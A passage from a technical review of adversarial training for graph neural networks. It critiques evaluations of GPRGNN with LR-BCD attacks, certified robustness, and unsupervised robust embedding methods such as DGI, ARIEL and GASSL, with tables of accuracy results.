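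Let G be the clean graph, and let f be a classifier with weights θ. E(θ) is f's error rate on the test nodes in G, and E_adv(θ) is its highest error rate on any permitted graph. A second classifier ignores the graph it receives and always outputs f's predictions for the stored graph G.

1. Changes to the input can't affect the second classifier, so its error rate under attack is E(θ).
2. An attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so E_adv(θ) ≥ E(θ) for all weights.
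3. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest clean error. With these weights, the second classifier's error rate under attack is E(θ*) = min E(θ) ≤ min E_adv(θ).

The stored graph is therefore at least as good a defence as the best possible result of adversarial training, and it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But it is useless for papers published after training, because G doesn't contain them, so an inductive test excludes this solution.

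An ordinary GNN has no component for storing a graph, but it can memorise predictions. Gosch and colleagues showed this with GPRGNN, a model that learns how much to rely on neighbours. They combined self-training with adversarial training in which the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contains. On Cora, the model's accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack changed that many edges. Its lowest accuracy under any of four attacks was 80.6%.

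Self-training makes this possible because the first model uses the clean edges to predict labels for all nodes, including the test nodes. The second model can then learn to match each node's word list to its predicted label without using the edges. Kipf and Welling's network without edges reached only 55.1% on Cora, so most of the remaining accuracy probably comes from the first model's use of the clean graph.

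### Self-training and the earlier gains

Xu and colleagues' objective sums the loss over every node in the graph, but only 140 of Cora's nodes had training labels. Gosch and colleagues say this method filled in the missing labels by self-training, so they trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with self-training, with adversarial training, and with both.

Self-training produced most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training without it could make the GCN less robust. The same pattern held with other architectures, on Citeseer, and with a training budget of 5% instead of 10%.

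Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, including those that introduced GraphAT, BVAT and LATGCN. All eight used transductive tests, so memorisation could have inflated their robustness figures too, although Gosch and colleagues reran only Xu and colleagues' approach.

### Learning how much to rely on neighbours

Gosch and colleagues' second objection concerns the GCN itself. Its averaging rule is fixed, so training can change what the nodes pass to each other but has little control over how much weight a neighbour gets. GPRGNN makes that weight learnable. An ordinary two-layer network first turns each node's features into class scores H, and the model then computes

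softmax(Σ_k γ_k S^k H), with k running from 0 to 10

S is the degree-scaled adjacency matrix from the GCN, so S^k H combines scores from nodes up to k steps away. Training adjusts the eleven coefficients γ_k along with the network's weights. The model ignores the edges if γ_0 = 1 and the rest are zero, and it averages once, like a single GCN layer, if only γ_1 is nonzero. APPNP, another common GNN, has the same form but fixes the coefficients in advance.

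The toy node shows why this can help. Its own feature is 0.2, and the average over its neighbourhood is 0.267 before the attack adds the false edge and -0.175 afterwards. A model that gives equal weight to the node's own feature and this average outputs 0.233 before the attack and 0.0125 after it, so the node barely stays in class A.

Ignoring the edges would protect this node even better, but the model would then misclassify some others. For example, a class A node with feature -0.1 and two neighbours at 0.8 looks like class B on its own, but the half-and-half model outputs 0.2 and classifies it correctly.

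Gosch and colleagues call adversarial training with learnable coefficients "robust diffusion". They also test ChebNetII, which writes the same kind of sum in Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers of the matrix.

### Why the number of changes per node matters

If the attacker is limited only by a global budget, adversarial training pushes GPRGNN towards ignoring the edges. Once the attacker has replaced all of a node's neighbours, the neighbourhood no longer helps to predict the node's class, so it is safest for the model to give it no weight.

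Capping edge changes at half the node's degree prevents this. For a node with d neighbours, the attacker can dilute the real neighbours most by adding d/2 false ones and deleting none. Real neighbours then still make up two thirds of the total. The neighbourhood remains informative, so using it still helps the model during training.

After training without the cap, the learned coefficients γ_0 and γ_2 dominated, γ_4 contributed less, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. Two steps can lead to a neighbour and back, so the even terms largely return the node's own information. Training without the cap also turned GPRGNN from a filter that smooths scores across edges into one that emphasises differences between linked nodes, while the model trained with the cap still smoothed scores.

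No previous attack on many nodes at once could respect such caps, so Gosch and colleagues created locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). Like PR-BCD, it searches random blocks of node pairs, but it enforces the budget differently.

1. Sort the candidate pairs by how strongly the search favours flipping them.
2. Go down the list and accept a pair if the global budget and the local budgets at both ends have room for it.
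3. Skip the other pairs, and stop when the global budget runs out.

This is fast but can miss better combinations. Suppose the candidate pairs are a-b, b-c and c-d, with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and each node allows one change. The procedure picks b-c first, which uses up the one change allowed for b and for c and blocks the other two pairs. Choosing a-b and c-d would have given a total of 1.6 instead of 0.9.

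Gosch and colleagues consider the procedure suitable because LR-BCD did about as well as PR-BCD when they removed the local limits. But those limits cause the problem. Without them, every flip counts equally toward a single total, so taking the highest-scoring flips is already the best choice. Accuracy under LR-BCD may therefore be a looser upper bound than the check suggests.

### Results on Citeseer

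The new experiments are inductive. For the small citation graphs, training uses 20 labelled nodes per class, and the test nodes, 10% of the graph, are added only after training. Self-training is legitimate here because it guesses labels only for unlabelled nodes outside the test set. In each training round, a new attack changes up to 20% of the edges. The final attack runs directly on the trained model, with a budget defined relative to the test nodes' edges.

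The table shows accuracy in percent when LR-BCD may change 25% of these edges. "Adversarial" training includes self-training. Soft Median is the defence Soft-Median-GDC.

| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, self-training only | Attacked, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 72.0 | 71.8 | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
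| GAT | 68.4 | 72.8 | 29.4 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| ChebNetII | 73.1 | 75.7 | 55.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 73.7 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Soft Median | 72.9 | – | 61.5 | – | – |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses only 3.6 points under attack, while the ordinary GCN loses 26.7. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this difference. For the GCN, self-training adds 9.2 points and adversarial training a further 1.7. For GPRGNN, the gains are 12.9 and 6.4.

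The comparison with Soft Median has a similar problem, because Soft Median received neither adversarial training nor self-training. GPRGNN beats it by 8.6 points after adversarial training, but by 2.2 points after self-training alone. Testing a self-trained Soft Median would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the extra labels.

The absolute figures are also uncertain. They are averages over three splits, and the standard error of GPRGNN's lead over the GCN is 4.2 points. In a separate set of runs in the same paper, the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 64.6% and the ordinary GCN 41.7%. The gap was 22.9 points, close to the earlier 24.8. GRAND, one of the defences that did relatively well in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, kept 59.7% in these runs.

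Most of the difference would have disappeared under much weaker attacks such as DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them without optimising the choice. After DICE had changed 25% of the edges, the ordinary GCN had 68.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained GPRGNN had 73.1%.

### Architecture, extra labels and attacks in training

Going from the ordinary GCN to the adversarially trained GPRGNN takes three steps: changing the architecture, adding self-training and adding adversarial training. This table gives the gain from each step in percentage points, again with LR-BCD changing 25% of the edges.

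| Dataset | GCN replaced by GPRGNN | Self-training added | Adversarial training added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 5.5 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Cora | 13.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| Cora-ML | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
| PubMed | 1.2 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 21.9 |

Adversarial training contributes between a tenth and three fifths of the total improvement. On Cora, it adds 2.4 points, which is about the size of the standard errors, so the new architecture and self-training account for nearly all the improvement there.

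How much of the gain is credited to each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. If a GCN first receives self-training and adversarial training, replacing it with GPRGNN adds 13.9 points on Citeseer, 11.7 on Cora, 15.0 on Cora-ML and 14.0 on PubMed. Adding adversarial training to self-training improved the GCN by only 1.0 to 3.6 points on the four graphs, and improved GPRGNN by more on each. This supports Gosch and colleagues' claim that a model must be flexible enough to benefit from training on edge changes.

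GAT also learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but its results are mixed. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under LR-BCD on Citeseer by 15.1 points beyond self-training, but it still ended up below the GCN, and Gosch and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust. Their PR-BCD results conflict with that conclusion. When they both trained and attacked with PR-BCD, GAT kept 59.8% accuracy at the 25% budget, compared with 43.8% for the GCN.

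### When training and test attacks differ

The attacks used to train and test GPRGNN can each have local caps (LR-BCD) or only a global budget (PR-BCD). The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy in percent for each combination of training and test attack at a test budget of 25%.

| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | Under LR-BCD | Under PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
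| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| Cora | LR-BCD | 82.4 | 70.0 | 60.9 |
| Cora | PR-BCD | 79.9 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | LR-BCD | 83.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 82.5 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| PubMed | LR-BCD | 80.5 | 74.7 | 59.9 |
| PubMed | PR-BCD | 80.4 | 76.3 | 68.8 |

Gosch and colleagues use Citeseer to argue that a model best resists the kind of attack it was trained on. On the other three graphs, the model trained with PR-BCD had higher average accuracy under both attacks, although its lead under LR-BCD was small. Capping the changes in training therefore did not generally improve robustness to capped attacks. Its measurable benefit was to raise clean accuracy, by 2.5 points on Cora and by about a point or less on the other graphs.

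GPRGNN trained without caps still uses the edges for many predictions. If it ignored them completely, its accuracy would be the same before and after an attack, but on Cora it falls from 79.9% to 66.3% under PR-BCD.

### Certified accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also certified the models by randomised smoothing. They drew 100,000 copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each absent edge with probability 0.01. The table gives the percentage of Citeseer's test nodes that each smoothed model classified correctly with a guarantee that the prediction would stay the same under the stated number of changes.

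| Model | No changes | 3 added edges | 5 deleted edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, trained with LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| GPRGNN | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, trained with LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained with PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

These guarantees don't depend on the strength of an attack, so they are the best evidence that adversarially trained GPRGNN is robust to a few edge changes. But they favour models that rely little on edges. A noisy copy of the full Citeseer graph would contain about 55,000 false edges and 1,900 real ones. The experiments use only the graph's largest connected part, whose noisy copies have fewer of both. Smoothing lowers the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% before any attack, because the GCN averages over the false neighbours.

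A network without edges would have the same accuracy in every column. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD comes close, losing only half a point.

### Squirrel, WikiCS and ogbn-arxiv

The trade-off is less favourable on Squirrel, the Wikipedia graph where linked pages often differ in class. Under LR-BCD at the 25% budget, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 15.8% for an ordinary GCN and from 40.0% to 28.4% for an ordinary GPRGNN. The adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 37.8% to 33.8%, but its clean accuracy was 4.2 points below the GCN's. With standard errors of 5.1 and 3.7 points for the two GPRGNN results under attack, the gain from adversarial training could be due to chance.

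Training raised GPRGNN's accuracy at the same budget from 59.6% to 67.0% on an artificial graph with two classes, where nodes were about four times as likely to link to the other class as to their own. Accuracy rose more on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, from 49.7% to 62.8%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

The results on ogbn-arxiv are much weaker. Every training node in this graph has a label, so self-training cannot contribute. Gosch and colleagues trained with a 5% budget, and the table shows accuracy in percent when the test attack could change 10% of the edges.

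| Model | Training attack | Clean | Under LR-BCD | Under PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPNP | None | 70.6 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 68.2 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| APPNP | PR-BCD | 68.2 | 52.6 | 44.7 |
| GPRGNN | None | 71.9 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.9 | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 70.3 | 52.7 | 44.4 |

Training GPRGNN with LR-BCD raised its accuracy under LR-BCD by 1.2 points but lowered it under PR-BCD by 1.9. Training it with PR-BCD lowered its accuracy under PR-BCD by 5.9 points. Contrary to the flexibility argument, APPNP benefited more than GPRGNN from training with LR-BCD, even though APPNP's coefficients are fixed.

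Gosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the graph's structure, since changing 1% or 2% of its edges is already very effective. In a more encouraging experiment, they trained GPRGNN with a 10% budget, and an attacker then had to change twice as many edges as after ordinary training to push its accuracy below that of a network without edges.

Adversarial training is at least now practical on larger graphs. Training with LR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv used under 20 GB of memory and took about ten seconds per epoch, whereas Xu and colleagues' method would have needed several terabytes of memory.

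### Graph transformers and later work

Graph transformers provide a test of the flexibility argument outside GPRGNN. In these models, each node can draw on every other node in the graph, weighted by learned comparisons between them. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) built adaptive attacks for five such models in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, then used their attack to train one of them, Graphormer.

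Graphormer adds a learned number b_s to the attention score of two nodes that are s steps apart. A single new edge can shorten paths between many pairs of nodes, but step counts are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot compute a gradient through them. Foth and colleagues treat an edge of weight w as having length 1/w and interpolate between the learned numbers. At a distance of 2.4, for example, the model uses 0.6 b_2 + 0.4 b_3. When every edge has the ordinary weight of 1, the distances and predictions stay the same.

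The test task is fake-news detection, where each graph is a tree of users who retweeted one story. The attacker can attach users from other trees but can't change the original edges. The training uses the "free" method, which updates the weights after every step of the attack. The model classifies whole graphs that were absent from training, so it can't solve the test by memorising clean graphs.

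A GCN benefited little from this training. Graphormer, which had been one of the least robust models, improved a great deal and became much more robust than the adversarially trained GCN on both datasets. Foth and colleagues attribute this to Graphormer's ability to learn which nodes to attend to.

Their experiment makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't separate it from others, because Graphormer differs from a GCN in much more than its attention weights. The attack on Graphormer also depends on the interpolation, an approximation that can fail. On another dataset, attacks transferred from a GCN did more damage to SAN, one of the transformers, than the attack designed for it. Some of the trained Graphormer's apparent robustness could therefore come from a weak attack.

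This is not an independent replication either, since three of the five authors also worked on the 2023 paper, and it covers injected nodes rather than edge changes between existing nodes. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark could have provided an outside test, but it excluded adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues use their generator to produce the edge changes, which avoids running a new gradient attack in every training round. This version did worse than PerturbEmbedding in their tests with randomly added edges. A stronger test would attack both methods with PR-BCD and LR-BCD, using nodes absent from training.

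## Robust embeddings learned without labels

Many graph encoders, including ARGA, are trained on an unlabelled graph before anyone has chosen a task. The user then freezes the encoder and later adds a small classifier or a clustering algorithm. Training uses no class labels, so there is no classification loss for an attacker to raise or for adversarial training to lower, and robustness has to be defined on the embedding itself.

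Defining robust embeddings as those that move little when the graph changes is inadequate. An encoder that gives every node the same embedding satisfies this definition perfectly but is useless. Shrinking all the embeddings would also satisfy it, without making any prediction harder to change.

### Adversarial training for DeepWalk

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, avoided the missing labels by attacking the loss that produces the embeddings. They worked with DeepWalk, which takes random walks through the graph and treats nodes that occur close together on a walk as related. Each node i has two trainable vectors, a target vector u_i and a context vector c_i. For a related pair (i, j), the loss is

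-log sigmoid(u_i·c_j) - Σ_k log sigmoid(-u_i·c_k)

where k runs over five randomly drawn nodes. Training pulls related vectors together and pushes random ones apart. Adversarial training adds the same loss computed on perturbed vectors. Each vector moves a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

Suppose the vectors of a related pair both have length 2 and their inner product is 3. The model then assigns a probability of 0.95 to the pair being related. If each vector can shift by ε = 0.9, the value used for Cora, the worst shift of u_i points opposite to c_j, and the worst shift of c_j points opposite to u_i. Together, these shifts reduce the inner product to 3 - 1.8 - 1.8 + 0.61 = 0.01 and the probability to 0.50.

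In LATGCN, training could reduce the effect of a hidden perturbation by enlarging one layer and shrinking the next. This doesn't work here because both vectors are perturbed. Doubling u_i and halving c_j keeps the inner product at 3 but increases the damage, which grows with the sum of the two vectors' lengths.

Dai and colleagues also shrink the perturbation for related pairs that are closely connected in the graph, since noise would stop their vectors from becoming similar.

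On clean graphs, the method raised node-classification accuracy by 5.1% on Cora, 6.5% on Citeseer and 5.2% on Wiki, a graph of linked web pages, relative to DeepWalk with the same loss. These figures are averages over training shares from 1% to 90%. Random noise at the same level had almost no effect (0.16% on Wiki). In the GCN experiments, random feature noise did about as well as adversarial noise, but the results may not conflict, because Dai and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise at equal length and did not tune the level of the random noise separately.

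Dai and colleagues also compared their method with AIDW, a version of DeepWalk with prior matching. AIDW did better than ordinary DeepWalk at node classification but poorly at link prediction, where adversarial training improved on its own baseline by an average of 4.6% over five graphs. They attribute AIDW's poor link prediction to excessive regularisation and mode collapse, a failure of generative adversarial networks in which the outputs lose their variety. AIDW also computes embeddings differently from their model, so the comparison is only weak evidence that adversarial training is the better regulariser.

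A second version restricts each perturbation to directions that lead towards the node's five nearest neighbours in the embedding space, so a perturbation can be interpreted as partly replacing the node with a similar one. This version did as well as the first at link prediction but improved node classification less. It is also unlikely to protect the embeddings against attacks, because attackers tend to connect dissimilar nodes.

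None of these experiments used an altered graph. Dai and colleagues instead measured the effect of perturbing finished DeepWalk embeddings. On Cora, adversarial shifts of length 2 lowered classification performance by 16.25%, and random ones by 3.35%. But an attacker normally can't edit embeddings. DeepWalk stores a vector for each node, so changing an edge after training has no effect until someone retrains the model. Any realistic attack on the graph is therefore a poisoning attack.

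### Information lost under attack

A later approach measures how much an attack reduces the information in an embedding. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, a different group from the one that trained GCNs on optimised edge changes in 2019, start from the mutual information I(S; e(S)) between a random input graph S and its embedding e(S). They define graph representation vulnerability (GRV) as

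GRV(e) = I(S; e(S)) - min I(S′; e(S′))

where the minimum covers all attacks S′ within the budget. A constant encoder has a GRV of zero, so minimising GRV alone would be pointless. The objective to maximise is instead

I(S; e(S)) - β max(GRV(e), γ)

with γ as a tolerance. If β = 1 and GRV exceeds γ, the two clean terms cancel and training maximises the information that survives the worst attack. Once GRV falls below γ, the penalty is constant and training maximises the information in the clean embedding.

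GRV has a serious weakness as a measure of robustness. S′ appears on both sides of the second term, so an encoder scores well if its embedding faithfully describes the attacked graph, including the false edges. The term does not require the embedding to stay near its original position. Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation. An earlier example used such a transformation, a rotation, to turn a smooth encoder into a fragile one, so the two encoders have exactly the same GRV.

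### The relaxed objective

Neither mutual information nor the worst attack distribution can be computed for a real graph. The definition does not even work in the transductive setting, because there is only one training graph, so S has one possible value and its mutual information with anything is zero.

Xu and colleagues replace it with the score from Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), an existing method for training encoders without labels. A discriminator D receives a node's embedding z and a summary vector z_G of the whole graph. It learns to distinguish real nodes from nodes with embeddings z̃ in a corrupted graph, and the score is

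E[log D(z, z_G)] + E[log(1 - D(z̃, z_G))]

Here the encoder and discriminator are both trained to raise the score, whereas in prior matching the encoder is trained to fool the discriminator. With β = 1, training alternates as follows.

1. Use PGD to find edge and feature changes that lower the score as far as possible. The training budget is 40% of the edges and a shift of 0.1 per feature.
2. Compare the scores of the clean and attacked graphs.
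3. If the difference exceeds γ = 0.005, update the encoder to raise the score on the attacked graph. Otherwise, update it to raise the score on the clean one.

The method is ordinary adversarial training with an unsupervised loss and a rule for when to stop defending. The encoder is a single-layer GCN.

### What the theorems guarantee

Xu and colleagues connect GRV to later tasks with a bound taken from work on images. If K classes are equally common, then every classifier built on the embedding has an error rate under attack of at least

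1 - (I(S; e(S)) - GRV(e) + log 2) / log K

The difference I - GRV is the information left after the worst attack. If too little is left, no classifier can succeed. This gives only a lower limit on the error, so it can rule out an encoder's robustness but not prove it.

The bound is also rarely informative. With seven classes, as in Cora, it is above zero only if less than 1.25 nats of information remain (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). An embedding that merely distinguishes Cora's 2,708 nodes carries 7.9 nats. With two classes, the bound is never above zero.

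For embeddings of a single bit, there is an exact relation:

GRV = 1 - H(0.5 + AG)

H is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no variable, and AG is the adversarial gap, which is how much the attack raises the best classifier's error rate. The GRV is 0.03 bits for a gap of 0.1 and 0.12 bits for a gap of 0.2, so a smaller GRV means a smaller gap.

The assumptions are very restrictive. There are two classes, only the edges depend on the class, and the features are random numbers centred on zero. The encoder adds up a node's neighbours' features and outputs the sign of a weighted sum. The attacker perturbs that sum directly instead of changing edges. Since the features are symmetric around zero whatever the class, the sign contains no information about the class, and the best classifier is right half the time before any attack. Where all the features are constant and the sign is informative, Xu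 and colleagues prove only that the GRV lies within a range, which is 0.03 to 0.12 bits for a gap of 0.2.

### The average gain of 16.5%

The experiments use three tasks on attacked versions of Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of political blogs without node features. All scores are percentages, and NMI stands for normalised mutual information.

| Task | Dataset | DGI | Best competing method | Xu and colleagues |
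| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node classification, accuracy | Cora | 69.3 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| Node classification, accuracy | Citeseer | 53.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Node classification, accuracy | Polblogs | 75.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Link prediction, AUC | Cora | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| Link prediction, AUC | Citeseer | 57.6 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| Link prediction, AUC | Polblogs | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Community detection, NMI | Cora | 30.3 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
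| Community detection, NMI | Citeseer | 8.5 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
| Community detection, NMI | Polblogs | 6.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 |

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 16.5% over existing methods. This is the mean of relative gains of 1.8% for node classification, 1.8% for link prediction and 45.8% for community detection. One result, community detection on Citeseer, contributes 11.7 of the 16.5 points because the score there doubled from a very low base.

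The reported average gain of 1.8% for link prediction is also wrong if "best baseline" means the highest-scoring one. On Citeseer, DGI trained with 10% of the edges randomly dropped scored 61.3, ahead of the new method's 59.8. Counting that result turns the average gain into a loss of 0.3%. The reported figure matches a comparison with the next-best baseline, which scored 57.6.

The comparison with DGI is more favourable to the method and a better test of the adversarial part, since DGI has a similar objective without it. The new method does better in all nine rows of the table, by 1.4 to 7.5 points in node classification. But the table has no scores on unperturbed inputs, so part of this lead could come from better embeddings in general.

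The test attack was the training attack with half the edge budget and different step sizes. It is partly adaptive because it targets the defended objective. A fully adaptive attack on node classification would differentiate through the encoder and the classifier together. An attack that only lowers the unsupervised score may use its budget on parts of the embedding that the classifier ignores. Xu and colleagues also tried four simpler attacks on Polblogs, such as flipping edges between well-connected nodes. Their method performed best under three of them, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

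Dai and colleagues' method, one of the competitors, was retrained on the attacked graphs. Its accuracy on Cora was 59.2%, compared with 56.2% for DeepWalk. This relative gain of about 5% is no larger than its gain on clean data.

### Contrastive learning and ARIEL

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise the same object in two altered versions. For graphs, the usual procedure makes two "views" by randomly deleting edges and hiding features. A node's embeddings in the two views form a positive pair, and all its pairings with other nodes are negative. The loss for a node is

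-log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ_k e^(s_k/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the positive pair, the s_k are the similarities of the negative pairs and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, a positive similarity of 0.8 and two negative ones of 0.1 and -0.2, the loss is 0.32. If the positive similarity falls to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.71.

An attacker can maximise this loss directly because it needs no labels, and ARIEL does so during training. *Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Regularization* (Feng, Jing and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARIEL for node embeddings, and *ArieL* (Feng, Jing and colleagues, 2023) extended it to whole graphs and added further tests. A different group developed GraphAT.

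1. Sample a subgraph, usually of 500 nodes, and make two random views of it, G_1 and G_2.
2. Starting from the unaltered subgraph, take five PGD steps on the edges and features to raise the contrastive loss against G_1. Up to 10% of the edges and 0.5 per feature may change.
3. Sample whole edges from the resulting probabilities. This gives the adversarial view G_adv.
4. Update the encoder to lower L(G_1, G_2) + a L(G_1, G_adv), plus a regulariser weighted by b.

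Sampling whole edges in step 3 avoids training on fractional edges. The limit of 0.5 on feature shifts is very loose. If features are 0 or 1, shifts of that size can make every feature equal to 0.5 and erase all feature differences between nodes. Five steps can reach the limit only with a step size of 0.1, the largest of the three that Feng and colleagues tried.

Their evidence that existing contrastive encoders are fragile is weak. They repeatedly removed 3% of the edges and features at random, and on Amazon-Photo, a graph of products bought together, the average similarity to the original embeddings fell below 0.5 after 30 rounds. By then only 40% of the edges and features remained, and a good encoder should produce different embeddings for a graph that has lost that much.

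### Why training collapsed

On Amazon-Photo, the encoder often learned nothing when trained with the adversarial view. Feng and colleagues attribute this to hard examples early in training, which can lead the encoder to assign higher similarity to a heavily altered pair than to a mildly altered one.

Their information regulariser penalises this. Let s(1,2) be the similarity of a node's embeddings in the two random views, and s(1,0) and s(2,0) their similarities to the node's embedding in the original graph. The penalty is the average over all nodes of

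max(2 s(1,2) - s(1,0) - s(2,0), 0)

If the two views have a similarity of 0.9 to each other but only 0.6 and 0.7 to the original, the penalty is 0.5. If their similarity to each other is only 0.5, the penalty is zero.

The justification is that each view derives from the original graph, so the views can't contain more information about each other than about the original. This is true of mutual information, which is an average, but not necessarily of each pair of embeddings. For example, if both random views lose the same edge and nothing else, their embeddings are identical but can differ from the original graph's embedding. The proof that extends the claim to pairs leaves out a sum over the possible original embeddings.

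The regulariser still works as a heuristic. On Amazon-Photo, every positive weight that Feng and colleagues tried prevented the collapse. The regulariser can't prevent every kind of collapse by itself, since an encoder that gives every node the same embedding has a penalty of zero. The negative pairs in the contrastive loss rule out such an encoder.

### ARIEL on clean and poisoned graphs

ARIEL builds on GRACE, a contrastive method, by adding an adversarial view. The table gives node-classification accuracy in percent from the 2023 paper. The last two columns compare DGI with RDGI, a 2020 version of Xu and colleagues' method.

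| Dataset | GRACE, clean | ARIEL, clean | GRACE, poisoned | ARIEL, poisoned | DGI, poisoned | RDGI, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 83.4 | 84.3 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 77.3 |
| Citeseer | 69.5 | 72.7 | 63.2 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| Amazon-Computers | 87.8 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 88.6 | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| Amazon-Photo | 92.6 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.1 | 93.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
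| Coauthor-Physics | 95.6 | 96.0 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| Facebook | 89.0 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 67.9 |
| LastFM Asia | 79.5 | 84.0 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 63.6 |

ARIEL is more accurate than GRACE on every clean graph, by 2.0 points on average. Its average lead on the poisoned graphs is 3.0 points, so much of its apparent robustness could come from its higher accuracy on clean graphs. Clean and poisoned results can't be compared exactly for the larger graphs, because the attack used subgraphs of 5,000 nodes. On Cora and Citeseer, where the attack used the whole graph, ARIEL's lead roughly doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8 points on Cora and from 3.3 to 6.0 on Citeseer. This suggests some real robustness to these attacks. On Cora, however, an ordinary GCN trained with labels scored 80.0% on the poisoned graph, almost the same as ARIEL.

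The poisoning attack, Metattack, changed 20% of the edges after a random 20% of the features had been hidden. Feng and colleagues do not describe adapting Metattack to the contrastive loss or the adversarial view, so the attack is transferred rather than adaptive. They also report each method's best result over six random seeds. The standard deviations, typically around one point, reflect only variation across label splits, so they understate the uncertainty.

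In an ablation on Cora and Citeseer, adding the adversarial view to GRACE with subgraph sampling raised accuracy by around 2%. The ablation had no control with a randomly generated third view, so it is unclear whether the encoder benefits from the view being adversarial or just from having an extra view.

RDGI scored below plain DGI on seven of the eight poisoned graphs. Feng and colleagues attribute this to RDGI being designed for attacks at test time, whereas they attacked before training. Its lower accuracy on clean graphs also contributes. On Cora, it trailed DGI by 2.4 points on the clean graph and 3.6 points under poisoning. The advantage that Xu and colleagues found did not hold under this attack.

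### Learning without negative pairs

*Graph Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2021) uses adversarial views to embed whole graphs, such as molecules. Its method, GASSL, uses no negative pairs. One copy of the encoder processes the graph, another processes a perturbed version, and training makes their outputs agree.

Without negative pairs, an encoder that gave every input the same embedding would achieve perfect agreement. GASSL uses two methods to avoid this collapse. It trains only one copy of the encoder by gradient descent and updates the other as a slow moving average of the first copy's weights. It also adds a small network to the first copy, trained to predict the second copy's output.

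GASSL perturbs the node features or the first hidden layer, but not the edges. It starts from random noise, takes gradient steps that increase the disagreement, and accumulates the weight gradients as FLAG does. The stated limit on the total perturbation is 0.008, but the printed algorithm draws each entry of the initial noise separately, between -0.008 and 0.008. With 128 hidden values per node, this noise has a total length of about 0.22 for an average graph in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. The gradient steps add at most 0.016 before the perturbation is last used in a weight update. These steps can still matter because they follow the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but showing that they do would require a test with the noise alone.

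Yang and colleagues ran another useful control, in which they trained the same pair of networks with hand-designed views, such as dropping nodes, and compared GASSL with the best of four. GASSL raised accuracy from 73.3% to 78.0% on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, and from 60.5% to 64.6% on PTC-MR, a set of chemical compounds. On the other four datasets the gain was about one point or less. GASSL's standard deviation is 2.0 points on COLLAB and 6.1 on PTC-MR, so only the COLLAB gain is convincing.

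They also claim to beat a supervised GCN on all four molecular datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, but on Tox21 the GCN scored 75.0 and GASSL 74.6. The results support GASSL as a way to make views automatically, but they provide no evidence about its resistance to attacks because all the test graphs were clean.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

All these evaluations keep the learned embeddings fixed and pass them to a simple classifier or other downstream method. None of the experiments described here tests whether the embeddings remain robust after fine-tuning, in which the user trains the encoder further on labels.

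Freezing the encoder gives limited protection. If no permitted attack moves an embedding by more than r, the score difference between two classes in a linear classifier changes by at most r‖w‖, where w is the difference between their weight vectors. No permitted attack can change a prediction whose margin is larger than this bound. But a classifier trained on clean labels can put a large weight on a small, fragile coordinate, which makes r‖w‖ large.

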